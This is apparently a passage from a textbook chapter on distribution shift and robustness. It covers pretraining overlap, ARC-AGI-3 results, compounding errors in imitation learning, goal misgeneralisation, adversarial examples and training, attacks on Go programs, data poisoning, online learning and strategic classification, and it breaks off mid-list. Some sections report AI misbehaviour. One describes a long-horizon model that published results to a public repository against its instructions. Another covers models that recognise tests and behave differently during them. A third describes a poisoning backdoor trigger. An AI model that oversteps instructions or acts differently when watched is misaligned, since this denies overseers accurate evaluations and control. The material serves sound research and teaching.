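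Yu and colleagues compared retraining a whole ImageNet network with retraining only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, a set of household objects in four visual styles, the unchanged features did better (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, which also has four styles, they matched full retraining on photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but did much worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). In most cases, the unchanged features did better the closer the test images were to ImageNet, which suggests that overlap between the pretraining and test data matters.

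The advantage on Office-Home vanished when the pretraining used images without their labels. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining on ImageNet's labels had revealed answers. The result is suggestive, but the advantage may also have vanished because features learned without labels are harder for a single layer to use. Freezing most of a network can also help for a reason unrelated to overlap, because it stops the network from adapting to incidental patterns in the training environments.

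The other evidence on pretraining is mixed. Miller and colleagues compared models pretrained on ImageNet with models trained from scratch. For CIFAR-10 and satellite images, both groups fell on the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data. For wildlife images, they fell on different lines. Pretraining did not make accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital any more predictable. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast, but its accuracy also varied more between copies.

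The distinction hardly matters for a user whose images resemble the pretraining collection, because P then covers Q, as every guarantee requires. It does matter for images unlike any in the pretraining or training data, because the argument about two worlds that no learner can tell apart applies to them however large the collection is.

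## Language models and agents outside their training conditions

An image classifier's training distribution P usually comes from a data set that people can inspect. A large language model's P covers much of the public web, along with books, code and other data its developer collected or generated, and most developers don't publish this data. This makes it hard to say which prompts are out-of-distribution, a term that could also mean more than one thing.

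### What counts as unfamiliar

Nearly every long prompt is outside the training conditions in the most literal sense, that it does not occur in the training data. If text has an entropy of 3 bits per token, there are about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, typical passages of 100 tokens. A training set of 10¹⁴ tokens can contain only a negligible fraction of them, yet models handle most new passages well.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, define in-distribution prompts as those whose wording and values are common in training text. Their out-of-distribution prompts change a detail that doesn't affect how the task is solved. For example, one task asks whether a price lies between two amounts, and the altered version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. This definition is workable, but every change they use lowers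 accuracy, so we can't tell from their examples how often models cope with unfamiliar prompts.

A third meaning concerns tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, treat the training data as a mixture in which each sequence comes from a randomly drawn task. The task takes the place of the coin in the bag-of-coins example, and the model has to infer it from the prompt. A prompt is unfamiliar if the mixture rarely or never produces its task. Their theory predicts that a mixture with more extreme tasks makes unusual tasks easier to identify but worsens generalisation when training data are scarce. They tested this on simulated numerical sequences, so it's unclear how large either effect is for web text.

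### Two operations on a word

Researchers can avoid the problem of unpublished data by creating the training distribution P themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. "Substitute" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row.

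The models got 100% of problems exactly right on combinations that appeared in training. Their results on new combinations of the same two operations were as follows.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except rotate twice | Rotate twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except substitute twice | Substitute twice | 100% | 0.01% |
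| Substitute, then rotate | Rotate, then substitute | 0% | 100% |

Substituting twice returns the original word, so the models in the second row only had to copy the input. Zhao and colleagues found that the models instead followed the most similar combination from training, substituting and then rotating. In the third row, the models wrote the steps in the order they had learned, and got the right answer only because the order doesn't affect the result.

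The first two failures look like the underspecification described in the previous section. In the second row's training data, a rotation always followed when a substitution came first, so a rule that ignored the second instruction in those cases would fit every training example. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four.

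Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data. Their experiments show that a model can write a correct step without having learned how steps combine. But training on only three combinations gave the models little evidence that operations combine freely, and a model trained on the web has seen far more examples of this. The models also generally recovered when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data showed the new combination. A model that had only memorised whole combinations would probably need many more examples.

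Model size is another limitation. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and the two existing models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned had 8 and 14 billion. All showed similar trends, but much larger models may behave differently. For commercial models with unpublished training data, nobody outside the developer can measure the distance between P and a test prompt.

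Other small models have done better on longer problems. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, to train them on arithmetic word problems with one to five steps. On problems with 11 or more steps, accuracy rose from 3% to 27% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 87% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, sometimes reduced accuracy on harder problems of two other types. The failures in Zhao and colleagues' experiments may therefore depend partly on the training method and the lack of pretraining. But accuracy in the 2026 experiments still fell as problems got longer, and the pretraining data may have included long problems.

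### Games kept out of the training data

If P is unknown, another approach is to keep the test secret. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of colored cells and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. The designers made the private games different from the public ones, and included only games that at least two of ten human testers could finish on the first attempt.

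A model's score on each level it completes is approximately

(human actions / model actions)²

so taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. The test stops a model that uses five times the human number. Finishing every level at that slowest permitted pace would still earn about 4%, but the best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. (An earlier version of the results, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, had a best score of 0.37%.) In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

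That last figure comes from the Standard harness, the common software ARC Prize uses to connect models to the games. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. With software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Standard harness scores are fairer for comparing companies, but they may underestimate what a model can do. If a model learned to build on its earlier reasoning, discarding that reasoning puts it outside its training conditions, whatever the game.

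The rise could mean that models now generalise better to unfamiliar problems, since memorised solutions can't easily explain high scores on private games. With the second set-up, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it wasn't finding solutions by trying everything.

Training could also have become broader, so that the private games are no longer far from P. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this can happen without a leak. A developer generates many similar puzzles, has a model solve them, keeps the solutions that an automatic checker accepts, and trains on those. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model whose written reasoning used the benchmark's code for colors, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or the code. This suggests the model was familiar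 with the format, but doesn't show how much of its score came from that familiarity.

Tests on other games can help show whether models' ARC scores have risen because they generalise better or because they've trained on similar puzzles. Better generalisation should raise scores on many kinds of unfamiliar game, while gains from training on similar puzzles should shrink as the games become less like ARC's. *Witness* (2026) provides such a comparison, with 17 private games whose rules do not appear in its public training games. It also divides its public validation games into those that combine known rules in new ways and those with entirely new rules.

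Opus 5 scored 43.4 on *Witness*, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the benchmark's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks this pattern fits training on a particular genre of puzzle, though *Witness* scores can't be used to identify what Anthropic trained on. These results are for Opus 5, so they don't settle the question for Astra.

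Public games are less useful for testing agents outside their training conditions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on ARC's 25 public games, but notes that the newer models tested were released after the games and may have trained on material about them.

A more direct test would be to delete the puzzle games from the training data and retrain the model, as the previous section described for images, but only developers can do this at full scale. Even if the model still performed well, the test would not show how far its skill extends beyond puzzles. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

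### How small errors compound

When a model acts repeatedly, its actions help determine its later inputs. A learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) can therefore reach situations that its training data barely cover, even if the environment hasn't changed (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*).

Imitation learning is the simplest case. A program learns to drive from recordings of an expert, and in situations the expert encounters, it chooses a wrong action with probability ε. Let each step of a trip cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the program is exactly where the expert would be. By the union bound, the probability of a mistake within the first t steps is at most tε, so the total variation distance between the program's situation and the expert's is also at most tε. The bound from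 the first section then limits the extra expected cost at step t to tε. Adding this up over T steps gives

extra cost ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) a bound of order εT² on the loss from mistakes. In the worst case, the loss does grow this fast until a mistake becomes almost certain. Suppose the error rate ε is 1% per step and the first mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the trip. The expected number of steps in the ditch is 0.53 for a trip of T = 10 steps and 37 for a trip of 100, about 70 times as many. If each mistake put the car in the ditch for only one step, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

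A test on held-out recordings of the expert would correctly measure an error rate of 1% but would not reveal this problem. More recordings don't help either if the expert never drives near the ditch, because they contain no examples of how to get back on the road.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects corrections where the learner actually goes:

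1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

If some policy has a low error rate ε on all the collected data, after enough rounds one of the learned policies has an error rate close to ε in the situations it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra loss over T steps is then about uεT, apart from terms that don't grow with T. With u = 5 and ε = 0.01, a trip of 100 steps has an extra loss of about 5 instead of 37. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also requires an expert who is available to label situations the expert would never have got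 into.

In an experiment from "A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" (2011), a program learned to steer a kart in a video game from screen images. Training on more recordings of the expert did not improve its driving. With DAgger, which also trains the program on how the expert would steer in situations the program itself reaches, it stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

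A language model faces a similar problem because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on solutions written by others, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts, as DAgger does, but with a score instead of a correction. Training on its own attempts may help explain why reinforcement learning did better on longer problems in Mordig and colleagues' experiments, although they emphasise that reinforcement learning encourages search while supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation.

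### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through randomly generated obstacle courses. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level.

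One agent was trained on video game levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the far right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned. The coin's position was in effect a spurious feature of the goal. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

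A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that stops working. Its failure is also harder to detect, because the agent would pass a test that measures only whether it can get through unfamiliar levels.

### Failures that need time to appear

Tests before deployment often cover shorter tasks than real use does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, employees saw several kinds of unwanted behavior that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, the model published its results in a public code repository, although its instructions were to post only to an internal channel. Earlier models had given up on that step.

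OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the new model to retain them. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

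A longer session is more likely to include a failure even if the risk per hour stays the same. With a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in each hour, 200 one-hour tests would find nothing 82% of the time, yet about one in ten 100-hour sessions would include a failure. If the risk rises during a session, perhaps because the model forgets its instructions, one-hour tests can't measure the later risk, however many are run.

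OpenAI's account gives no failure rates, and no outside party confirms its judgement of severity. But a company has little reason to invent failures of its own tests, so the account is good evidence that such gaps occur. It is weaker evidence that the new tests have closed them, because tests built from past incidents cover failures that somebody noticed, and the next model may fail in other ways.

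### When a model can recognise a test

Estimating deployment behavior from a test requires test cases and deployment cases to be exchangeable. They aren't if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The signs of a test then act like the red pixel in the photographs of cats and dogs. A model that follows the rules and one that follows them only when it sees signs of a test can produce the same results on every test case, so making the test longer doesn't help tell them apart.

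Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the cases it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in deployment. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked models which ones came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the human comparison group reached 0.92.

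A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not behave differently when it does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, provides some evidence on both points. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognizing tests, misaligned behavior increased in some cases. This suggests that recognizing the tests affected the results, though suppressing internal activity can also have other effects.

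The 13% figure includes only suspicions that the model stated, so the true share could be higher. Training a model not to mention them would lower the figure without making the tests any more like deployment. Building tests from real sessions, as OpenAI did, removes some of the clues, such as tidy files and implausibly convenient chances to misbehave. Researchers can measure at least part of the remaining difference by asking models to tell the new tests from real sessions and checking whether they do better than chance.

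## Adversarial inputs and learning without a distribution

Testing a model on randomly drawn cases estimates its average performance. An opponent who chooses the cases can make the same model fail far more often, just as deliberately chosen errors on a noisy channel do more damage than random ones. Some models can be trained to resist this, but the training has drawbacks. Some learning guarantees assume no distribution at all.

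### Small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It multiplies each input by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog".

Suppose each of the 10,000 inputs changes by 0.01, up or down at random. Each change moves the score by 0.0001, but most of these movements cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. An opponent who knows the weights can instead raise every input with a positive weight and lower the rest. Every change then raises the score, for a total increase of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.

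If a photograph of a cat scores 0.5, the opponent can always alter it so that it is classified as a dog. By Hoeffding's inequality, random changes of the same size do this with probability below e⁻¹²⁵⁰, so testing with random noise would almost certainly not reveal the problem. With n inputs, the opponent's change moves the score √n times as far as a typical random change, so the problem is worse for larger images.

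Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Their "fast gradient sign method" applies it to neural networks. It computes whether raising each input value would raise or lower the loss, then moves every value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images, although people could still read them. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Adding random noise of the same size during training hardly helped.

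The explanation is exact for linear classifiers but doubtful for deep networks. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, applying a single linear rule within each of a huge number of small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered copy usually lie in different regions, and that there are more region boundaries along the harmful direction than along a random one. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image, but neighboring regions could still have similar rules, which would support a weaker version of the explanation. The attack works whether or not that version is correct.

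### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training builds the opponent into the objective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) writes it as a minimisation around a maximisation:

minimise over h: the average over (x, y) from P of [ the maximum of L(h(x + δ), y) over all allowed changes δ ]

Usually δ can change each input by at most ε. This is robust optimisation again, where U contains every distribution an opponent can produce by moving each example from P within that limit. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it by moving the input in several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and moving it back within ε of the original whenever it goes too far. Training then updates the network on the altered example.

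For a linear classifier, the change that attains the inner maximum lowers the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1 in the example above. Training can therefore reduce this drop by making the classifier rely on fewer inputs.

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary data. Suppose each of the 10,000 inputs leans towards the correct label by 0.02 on average, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The score then averages 2 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. An opponent who can change each input by 0.04 can move the score by 4 and cut the accuracy to 2.3%. Suppose we add one more input that is always 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only this input stays at 90% under the same attack. Adversarial training selects this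 classifier over the first, which lowers accuracy on ordinary data by 7.7 percentage points.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated how much ordinary accuracy 186 image classifiers lose by being robust, comparing each with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. Classifiers designed to resist changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the average loss was 8.5 points. About half of the comparisons use a similar design rather than the same one. Leaving those out reduces the CIFAR-100 figure to 14.0 points but hardly changes the others.

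The next table shows the current performance of strong classifiers. The CIFAR rows are the leading entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The ImageNet row comes from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues' *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
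| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

An ordinarily trained network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 94.8% without an attack and 0.0% with one. The leading entry seems to lose only about one point of accuracy without an attack, but it is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set contains. The 2017 paper's network scored 87.1% without an attack and 44.0% with one, so the best accuracy under attack has risen by about 30 points since then, with far more training data.

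Perfect accuracy under attack is probably impossible on CIFAR-10, because some of the altered images mislead people too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading network, showed a few people the 2,629 attacked images that this network got wrong. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%. That assumption is generous and the group was tiny, but these weaknesses probably don't account for the whole gap of about 17 points between people and the network.

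All of these figures are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, because attacks that haven't been tried might succeed. One RobustBench entry dropped from 71.3% to 64.2% when evaluators also tried images designed to fool the model it was based on. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training, but its network is partly random, and its developers ran the evaluation themselves with a different version of the attack. The result won't be comparable with the leaderboard's until others have tried to break the defense.

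A classifier that resists small changes may still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues paired up four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for images that the two classifiers in a pair put into different classes. Sixty people then chose between those two classes. Each classifier matched a person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time.

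The first figure is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the two classifiers in a pair disagree about every picture. Each human answer therefore matches exactly one of them, and the four had to average 50%. A better comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

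### Superhuman at Go, and beaten by a weak player

Image classifiers may be fragile because they aren't good enough yet. The board game Go offers a test of this explanation, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

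The attacker was another program, trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but not read its parameters. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to let it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily. Experts learned to use its trick themselves, and the trick also worked on several other superhuman programs.

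Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was training on positions from known attacks, which KataGo's developer had already done. The second was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The rows below involve different attackers.

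| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of games in the third row won only 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 positions. After nine rounds, that program also won the great majority of its games against all the earlier attackers it had met in training. But a good record against known attacks only averages over those attacks, and a new opponent's strategy doesn't come from the same distribution. Training the two attackers in the nine-round rows took less than 5% and 26% of the computing power that had gone into the defended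 program.

Most of the successful attackers found new variants of the ring. People see little difference between the variants, so the programs had evidently not learned the general idea. The transformer also failed, so the network's design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

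This is strong evidence that excellent average play doesn't imply worst-case strength. Go should be an easy case for robustness, since an attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo trained against an opponent from the start. The results don't rule out a robust Go program. Defending against any one fixed attack was easy, and training against a large enough variety of attacks might close the gap between average and worst-case strength.

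### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before training by tampering with the examples, which is called data poisoning. If the attacker controls 1% of the training data, the distribution the learner sees is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of P, so the model with the lowest risk on the poisoned distribution has a risk under P at most 2 percentage points above the best in its class. This bound limits only the average loss under P. For example, the attacker might add a small yellow square to 100 of 10,000 training photographs and label them all "cat". A network can fit these examples by learning that the square means "cat", without losing any accuracy on other photographs. Testing on clean data won't reveal the problem because none of the photographs contain the square, yet the attacker can later get any photograph classified as a cat by adding it.

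### A game without a distribution

Online learning drops the distribution altogether. A learner plays T rounds with the advice of N experts, where an expert can be anything that makes predictions, such as a fixed model. In each round:

1. The learner gives each expert a probability.
2. An adversary, who knows the learner's method and everything that has happened so far, assigns each expert a loss between 0 and 1.
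3. The learner picks an expert at random with the chosen probabilities and suffers that expert's loss. It then sees the losses of all the experts.

The losses need not be i.i.d. The goal is low regret, which is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Universal codes have the same goal, with log loss. The learner has to randomise, because an adversary can make a predictable learner wrong in every round. If one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, the better expert is wrong in at most half of those rounds.

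The standard method is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. After each round, Hedge multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets the speed of learning, and it chooses experts with probabilities proportional to their weights. With η = √(8 ln N / T), whatever the adversary does,

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this gives √(10,000 × 4.605 / 2) ≈ 152. The learner therefore does at most about 1.5 percentage points worse per round, on average, than the best expert, without knowing in advance which expert that will be.

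The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at N. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies W by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). This is the inequality that gave the factor exp(λ²/8) in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, except that the randomness now comes from the learner's own choice and not from the data. After T rounds, with a total expected loss of L, W is at most N exp(−ηL + η²T/8). But W is also at least the weight of the best expert, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. Comparing the two gives

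L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

and the stated η makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

Hedge is close to the best possible. If a separate fair coin toss set each expert's loss to 0 or 1 in each round, any learner would lose 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds. The luckiest of 100 experts would lose only about 4,875, so no method can guarantee a regret much below 125.

Dividing the regret bound by T gives √(ln N / 2T), which is almost the same as the i.i.d. margin for a finite class of models, so for finite classes the guarantee is only slightly weaker without a distribution. An online guarantee also implies an i.i.d. one. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) notes that, when some rule in the class is perfect, a method with expected regret of at most εT can be turned into one that learns from T independent examples with expected error of at most ε.

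### An error in every round

Infinite classes are different. Consider threshold rules on the interval from 0 to 1, which label a point 1 if it is at or above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of these rules is correct.

Learning a threshold from i.i.d. data is among the easiest learning problems. After n examples, a learner can place its threshold between the highest point labelled 0 and the lowest point labelled 1. It can then misclassify a new point only if that point falls between those two, which would make it either the highest 0 or the lowest 1 among all n + 1 points. Because the points are exchangeable, the probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.2% after 999 examples.

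An adversary can do much better by repeated bisection. It shows the learner the point ½, waits for the prediction and declares the opposite label correct. If that label is 1, the threshold must lie at or below ½, and the next point is ¼. If it is 0, the next point is ¾. The adversary can continue forever, always choosing the middle of the remaining interval. After 20 rounds, the learner has made 20 errors, and a threshold in an interval about a millionth wide still fits every label. Randomising its predictions only halves the learner's expected number of errors, because the adversary can choose the labels by tossing a fair coin, and some threshold will still fit them all.

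The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make while keeping the labels consistent with some rule in the class. The adversary's plan is a tree. The first input is at the root, and each of the two possible labels leads to a branch with its own next input. The dimension is the largest depth d at which some tree has each of its 2ᵈ paths of labels consistent with a rule in the class. If all inputs at the same depth had to be the same, this would be the VC dimension. The adversary gains extra power by adapting each input to the previous labels. *Online Learning* (2011) points out that thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

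The dimension becomes finite when inputs have limited precision. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) gives it as log₂ n for thresholds on n possible points, or about 20 for a million points. A learner can make only about that many errors by predicting the label given by most of the thresholds that fit the labels seen so far, because each error then eliminates at least half of them.

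### Adversaries with limited aim

Bisection requires the adversary to place points with ever greater precision, which a smoothed adversary can't do. In each round it chooses a distribution, which may depend on earlier rounds, and the input is drawn at random from it. The density of this distribution can be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform one. With σ = 1 the inputs are i.i.d. (though the adversary may still choose the labels), and as σ approaches 0 the setting approaches the worst case.

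Suppose σ = 0.01, so that the adversary can't concentrate its draws on less than 1% of the line. The learner can run Hedge on a million evenly spaced thresholds, and its regret against the best of them over 10,000 rounds is at most √(10,000 × 13.8 / 2) ≈ 263. The best threshold overall may lie between two of these, but it disagrees with either neighbor only on points in a gap a millionth wide. Each draw lands in a given gap with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and with about 99% probability, no gap receives more than ten points. In that case the total regret is at most about 273, while an adversary that could choose each point exactly could force 5,000.

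*Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) extends this idea to other classes. Its regret bounds depend on the VC dimension, rather than the Littlestone dimension, and on how many pairs of rules are needed to enclose every rule in the class between two that rarely disagree. The 2021 paper shows that for some classes of VC dimension d, a smoothed adversary can still force a regret of order √(dT log(1/(σd))), so the adversary's advantage grows only slowly as σ shrinks and it can target inputs more precisely.

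Computation is a separate obstacle, since a grid of rules becomes enormous for richer classes. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) gives algorithms that instead call an ordinary empirical-risk minimiser as a subroutine. Precision has a larger effect on running time. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* proves that the total running time of such algorithms must grow at least like 1/√σ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

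The smoothed model suits low-dimensional problems with noisy measurements better than images. If noise spreads each of 10,000 pixels over 1% of its range, then σ is 0.01^10,000 and log(1/σ) is about 46,000. A regret bound of order √(dT log(1/σ)) is then useful only when T is well above 46,000 × d. The model also assumes noise that is absent when someone submits an exact digital file.

### When the best expert is poor

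Low regret means doing nearly as well as the best expert, but the best expert may perform poorly. If each of 100 experts is wrong in at least half of 10,000 rounds, Hedge's guarantee allows at least about 5,152 errors.

This can happen even when the experts' predictions together contain everything the learner needs. Suppose one expert is always right for the first 5,000 rounds and always wrong afterwards, a second does the reverse, and the others are wrong half the time throughout. Every expert makes 5,000 errors, but switching from the first to the second at the right moment would avoid them all. The learner can compete with that strategy by treating each combination of two experts and a switching time as a separate expert. There are about 99 million combinations, but the regret bound rises only from 152 to 303. Since the best combination makes no errors, the learner is guaranteed to make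 at most 303, instead of 5,152. Allowing more switches would raise the bound further, and comparing against a different strategy doesn't help if none of the experts' predictions are good.

Regret also measures every expert's loss on the sequence of events that actually occurred. If people adapt to whichever rule is in force, another expert's rule might have led to a different sequence, so that expert's recorded loss doesn't show how well the rule would have done.

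## People and data that respond to the deployed model

When a bank or a school uses a model to make decisions about people, those people can change the data it receives about them. The deployment distribution Q then depends on which model the institution deploys. Unlike an adversary who seeks errors, an applicant only wants a favorable decision, which is sometimes the correct one.

### Raising the bar

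Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a school that considers the number of books in an applicant's home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of unread books. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues model it as a game:

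1. The institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people.
2. Each person, knowing the rule, may change their features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). They do so only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth to them.
3. The institution applies the rule to x′. Its decision counts as correct if it matches the true label of the original x.

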